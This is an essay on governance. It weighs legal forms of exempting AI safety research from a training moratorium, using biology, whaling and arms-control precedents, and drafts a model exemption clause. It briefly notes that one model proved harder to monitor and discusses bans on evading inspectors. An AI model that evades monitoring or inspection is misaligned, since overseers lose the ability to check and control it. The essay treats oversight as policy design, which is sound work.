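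The monitoring requirement has a more serious problem. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol by testing Astra after training it. If a threshold had fallen between the two models, the company would have had to predict the change from Sol or smaller models, and nobody has yet shown that such predictions are reliable. Drafters who adopted thresholds would have to decide whether to accept such predictions as evidence or let someone train a model above the threshold in secure conditions and test it.

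## Choosing and policing a form of exemption

Biologists, whalers and arms-control negotiators have tried the main forms of legal exemption. A law can ban only named experiments, let researchers certify themselves, grant waivers case by case, permit research done for certain purposes, or confine research to a secure shared facility. Some exemptions that seemed sensible failed badly.

### Stopping only named experiments

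In July 1974 eleven biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explained in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974) that they were worried about *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use to copy DNA and that also lives in the human gut. The first type of experiment would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group asked researchers to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA, but did not ask them to stop. In DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg recalls that the group realised not every conceivable experiment was dangerous.

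The biologists wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They therefore asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards of those same molecules.

Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and concluded, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, with precautions ranging from a ban on eating in the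 laboratory to airlocks and compulsory showers, and kept a short list of experiments on hold, including work with toxin genes. NIH issued detailed rules in 1976, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

An AI moratorium could ban training runs above a certain size, methods designed to evade inspectors, and systems that build their successors without human involvement. All other research would remain legal, so most safety researchers would never have to apply for permission.

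Even a short list needs precise wording. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that when a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop training and fine-tuning it, and all developers should stop publishing related research. They are less certain that the related research itself should stop. During the pause, the developer would study the model, perhaps with interpretability methods, and make it safer, perhaps by fine-tuning it. Because the pause also covers fine-tuning, a legal version would have to say which fine-tuning could continue.

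The biologists had several advantages that a drafter of AI rules would lack. NIH funded most recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, whereas AI companies pay for their own research. The biologists had also raised concerns themselves, before anyone had built an industry on the technique. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubts that the same approach would work where economic self-interest is strong. Signs of this interest had already appeared in 1974, when Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause.

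Biologists could also weaken the organisms they worked with. One level of the NIH rules required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. An ordinary AI model, if stolen, works as well for the thief as for its developer. The closest equivalents to weakened bacteria would be models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts both in its lowest category of readiness, for technology that lacks working prototypes.

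At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that researchers who believed in their mission of controlling cancer should accept some risk, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. An alignment researcher could make much the same argument against a moratorium.

### Letting researchers certify themselves

The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. But Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets any member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987 and killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it began a second programme, JARPA II, with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan sold the meat,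 as the convention allowed.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled against JARPA II in March 2014 by 12 votes to 4. The judges accepted that the programme involved activities that could broadly count as science. They asked whether its design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives", and expected Japan to explain why they were. They did not try to determine Japanese officials' hidden motives, and did not treat the sale of meat as proof of bad faith.

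Japan could not explain this adequately. It had roughly doubled its target for minke whales from the earlier programme without a convincing scientific reason, and had given little consideration to non-lethal methods. It then caught far fewer whales than its target, including only 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, but neither lowered the target nor changed the research plan. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's objectives. JARPA II also had no end date.

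The drafter can use the court's test. An official who doubts that a company's honesty research is sincere can ask why the work requires such a large model, whether a frozen model would be enough, and what the last three projects found. These questions are much easier to answer than whether the company is sincere.

The timing of the judgment is less encouraging, because the court ruled 27 years after the Antarctic research began. Japan started a smaller programme the year after the ruling, with a target of 333 minke whales, and in 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A wrongly issued whaling permit leads to the deaths of a limited number of whales, but a wrongly self-certified training run could produce a dangerous model within months, and thieves might have copied its weights before a court ruled against the company.

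### Granting waivers case by case

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function research, experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily transmitted between mammals. A funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. NIH counted 21 projects stopped by the pause and allowed ten of them to resume over the next three years, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had been adapting the virus to infect mice so they could test treatments. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process for the riskiest proposals.

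Waivers allowed useful work to continue when a broad definition had covered it, but some of the most important decisions were about whether a project needed a waiver at all. In 2016 NIH staff accepted that experiments on bat coronaviruses, planned by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance with a laboratory in Wuhan, fell outside the pause. They required the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH later accused EcoHealth of failing to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. Setting a measured level of danger at which work must stop was a good idea, but NIH relied on the researchers to do the measuring, even though a high result would halt their own work.

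In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials replaced the existing policy, and he gave them 120 days to do it. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some tuberculosis studies, and the officials missed their deadline. A researcher whose waiver depends on unfinished rules may have to wait indefinitely.

The MIRI draft has a waiver of this kind. Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The exceptions can cover training runs above the main ceiling and can include a presumption of approval for smaller runs. The draft gives no criteria for granting an exception and no deadline for a decision.

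The American virus pause applied only to federally funded work, and officials could only ask private laboratories to join. A waiver system for AI would need legal power over private companies. A mistaken waiver would also be harder to reverse. Officials can tell a laboratory to destroy its virus samples and can then inspect its freezers, but they cannot check every computer that might hold a copy of a model.

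### Permitting research by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits countries from developing or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The negotiators had good reason to word it this way, because developing a vaccine against anthrax requires access to anthrax.

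The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and officially made vaccines and other medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The convention has never had inspectors who could visit institutes like his.

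An exemption based on purpose can also cause disputes when no one is hiding a weapons programme. In 2001 American journalists reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. Officials defended the work as protective because it helped them understand the threat, but critics thought it violated the convention. A dangerous-capability evaluator who retrains a model to find out what a criminal could do with it might face the same dispute.

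This precedent is worrying for AI because the visible differences between permitted and forbidden work would be even smaller. An inspector at a supposed vaccine plant could at least look for equipment too large for making vaccines, or for animals that researchers had exposed to airborne germs. A cluster training a more honest model looks exactly like one training a more capable model. Purpose may help as an additional requirement, but a drafter should not rely on it to limit what people can train.

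### Using a secure shared facility

In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked upstairs. Over the next few years, the dozens of laboratories that held samples destroyed them or sent them to one of two official collections, now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian laboratory that once belonged to Biopreparat. A World Health Organization committee reviews proposals for research on the live virus, and the organisation regularly inspects both sites. No known smallpox infection has occurred since 1978.

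This is the strongest precedent for letting safety researchers use a model too dangerous to release. The MIRI draft would apply the idea to testing. Officials could require evaluations of newly trained models and would carry them out only at their own facilities or in monitored clusters. *Taking Control* would go further by letting MAGIC train models that nobody else could.

But the smallpox arrangement also shows the limits of guarding a physical sample. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. Two years later, Canadian researchers told the World Health Organization that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus thought to be extinct in nature, using its published genetic sequence and DNA bought by mail for about $100,000. They published their methods in 2018. Anyone with similar skills could now use much the same methods to try to make smallpox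 without access to the samples in Atlanta or at Vector.

An AI facility would be more vulnerable on both counts. One stolen file of weights could supply any number of users, and a researcher could leave knowing an important training method. Other groups could learn what to try just from hearing that a new design had worked. Guards and disconnected computers can protect weights, but a facility that trains new frontier models also produces knowledge about how to train them. A facility that only studies existing models produces much less of this knowledge, so the drafter should make permission easier to get for studying existing models.

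### The drafting choices

The list of permitted activities comes first, because it determines how many people will need to apply for permission. The precedents support listing what researchers do, such as running a frozen model or training a tool that reads its internal activity, rather than naming fields such as alignment. They also support a ban on selling what an exempt project produces. Japan's whalers could sell their research specimens, which gave them a reason to keep whaling, and a company that can sell the results of its honesty experiments has a similar reason to keep experimenting. If methods from exempt projects regularly appear in new products, the list is too broad.

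The drafter then has to set limits on computing and further training. To stop developers from evading these limits by splitting up large runs, the totals should include what a model's ancestors received after the moratorium began. A small amount of training can sometimes make a model much more capable, so researchers should also have to stop if capability tests show more than a small gain, and someone other than the researcher should run some of those tests. Officials should be suspicious if many projects use just under the maximum, because the amount that research requires would not naturally cluster there.

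A public body should decide which applications to approve, because a panel of companies that decided which rival could train its next model would be taking a serious legal risk. In a 2026 analysis, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement between competitors to slow AI development could count as an illegal restriction of output under American antitrust law. A court would look more favourably on an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company chose its own timetable. The public body's members will need recent technical experience, which most people acquire at AI companies, but they should not own shares in those companies or expect to return to them. The system needs outside review if nearly every approval goes to a few large developers, or if hardly any difficult cases reach the body because junior staff have decided that the rule doesn't apply.

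The burden of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Officials should have to give a reason for stopping someone from studying a frozen model, because requiring her to prove that interpretability is harmless could mean years of paperwork. A company that wants to train a new frontier model should have to prove that it needs one, and reviewers can test that claim with the whaling court's questions about size, alternatives and results. The burden is a formality if reviewers who approve an application cannot say what evidence would have made them refuse it.

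A publication rule that required review only for results with a demonstrated capability use would exempt most papers. Researchers will also make dangerous discoveries by accident, and the MIRI draft would have each country set up a secure system for reporting and containing them. For this to work, a researcher who reports a cheaper training method must not be punished for finding it. Reviewers should also keep their decisions confidential, since competitors who learned that a paper on learning rates had been suppressed would know where to look. If authors start leaving out obvious experiments or stop submitting papers, the rule is probably leading them to hide results.

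Outside inspectors need access to code, data and people as well as chips. Under the MIRI draft, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report all the code and data beforehand, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The draft would also cancel any nondisclosure agreement that stopped a whistleblower from reporting a violation, and require countries to offer whistleblowers asylum.

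Some of these methods are closer to ready than others. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to protecting whistleblowers. They think placing auditors inside companies would take significant effort, and that AI systems able to audit other AI work do not yet exist in usable form. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. If whistleblowers keep reporting violations that the inspectors missed, the inspectors probably lack access or expertise.

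Researchers also need a way to appeal. In the MIRI draft, a country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If officials stop a researcher's project, she can ask the body's research division to clarify or move the boundary, but she has no right to an independent decision. An appeal tribunal should include technical experts and have its own deadline for ruling. If only companies with large legal departments appeal, universities are probably abandoning projects they should be able to defend.

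The last choice is when the exemption and the permissions granted under it should expire. The MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years but has no end date. That makes sense for a moratorium whose length depends on scientific progress, but an individual permission should expire unless its holder can show results. The exemption itself should also expire, because the amount of computing that seems harmless today might produce a dangerous model in five years. A warning sign would be permissions that are routinely renewed while their holders keep promising the same results.

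### A model clause

The clause below combines several of these forms. It is written for a moratorium that forbids training new models above 10²⁴ FLOP, any further training of existing models above that size, and research that would make frontier models more capable or cheaper to train. The clause is not taken from any existing proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

> **Exempt safety research**
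>
> 1. *Study and theory.* Anyone may do theoretical research, run an existing model, and study or adjust its internal activity. Anyone may also train tools for studying or adjusting that activity if the tools cannot work as general-purpose models. If the Board lists a model as dangerous to run, people may study it only at an approved site.
>
> 2. *Further training.* A registered researcher may train a copy of an existing model with up to 10²¹ FLOP, counting all training that the copy and its predecessors have received since the moratorium began. The researcher must stop and tell the Board if the copy becomes more capable than the Board's published margin allows. Evaluators may exceed the margin at an approved site if they delete the copy after testing.
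>
> 3. *New frontier models.* The Board may permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP at a public facility. The applicant must prove that no existing or smaller model could answer the research question, that the run is no larger than necessary, and that the answer could affect a decision to end the moratorium.
>
> 4. *Use.* Nobody may sell or release a model trained under this clause, or use it to develop a more capable one, without separate permission.
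>
> 5. *Publication.* Researchers may publish freely unless a test has shown that their result makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They must send such a result to the Board, which has 30 days to restrict it to approved readers for up to one year. If the Board does not reply, they may publish.
>
> 6. *Decisions and appeals.* Board members may have no financial interest in an AI developer. The Board must give written reasons for stopping, refusing or restricting any work. If it does not answer an application under paragraph 3 within 90 days, the applicant may not proceed. An independent tribunal must decide any appeal within 60 days.
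>
> 7. *Inspection.* Inspectors may examine exempt work and interview staff without notice. No contract may prevent anyone from reporting a violation.
>
> 8. *Expiry.* Registrations and permissions last two years. This clause lapses after four years unless the legislature renews it.

The Board's silence has opposite effects in paragraphs 3 and 5 because an official's failure to respond should not block a paper's publication or allow a company to get a new frontier model.

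### Three applications

Suppose a university group wants to find out how gpt-oss-120B represents a statement that it has other reasons to treat as false. The moratorium covers this model because of its size. Paragraph 1 lets the researchers download it, train sparse autoencoders and strengthen particular patterns without asking anyone. If they want to train a copy to be more honest, a run the size of the hidden-habit experiment would use less than 1% of the limit in paragraph 2. They would have to register and to run the capability tests, but would not have to persuade a panel that honesty is worth studying.

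Their work could still advance capabilities. If they discover that the model makes little use of a fifth of its layers, they have to send the result to the Board only if they also show that a version without those layers is cheaper to train and works just as well. They can publish a description of the layers without review, and an engineer elsewhere can easily infer that the layers could be removed. The clause allows this risk because reviewing every description of a model's internals would stop much of the field.

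The group would have more trouble studying GPT-6 Astra. The Board might reasonably list it as dangerous to run because it can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI would not have to give outsiders access. A legislator who wanted universities to check the company's claims about monitoring would have to add a right of access, perhaps at a public facility.

In the second case, a mathematician proves a theorem about how the best learning rate changes as a network gets deeper. She hopes it will help explain when training produces unexpected goals. She can write up, teach and publish the theorem without permission, even though engineers might one day use it to train models more cheaply. If she tries the theorem on a small language model and halves the computation needed to train it, she must submit the result to the Board. The Board could then restrict the experiment and the adjusted settings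 but let her publish the theorem, provided the theorem alone did not make the method obvious.

She might be tempted to skip the experiment, since the paper comes under review only if someone tests it. Officials could discourage this by testing promising papers themselves, but they would first have to find those papers.

Finally, a company asks to train a new frontier model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to find out whether people can still monitor the reasoning of a model more capable than Astra. The question is important and the company may be sincere, but the Board should probably refuse the first application, because researchers can still learn more from Astra and from smaller models. Japan had no good answer when judges asked why it needed to kill twice as many whales, and the company would likewise have to explain why it needs five times the ceiling.

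The application would be stronger near the end of the moratorium, when researchers might have already done the smaller experiments. The Board could approve a single run at the public facility, choose the monitoring tests beforehand, and let outside researchers carry them out. It could publish the monitoring results without the training method. Some knowledge would still spread, because the engineers would remember how they trained the model and competitors would learn that such a model was possible.

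Paragraph 4 would bar the company from selling the new model or using it to build the next one. If the company withdrew its application on learning this, the Board would have fairly strong evidence that it had applied for one of those purposes.
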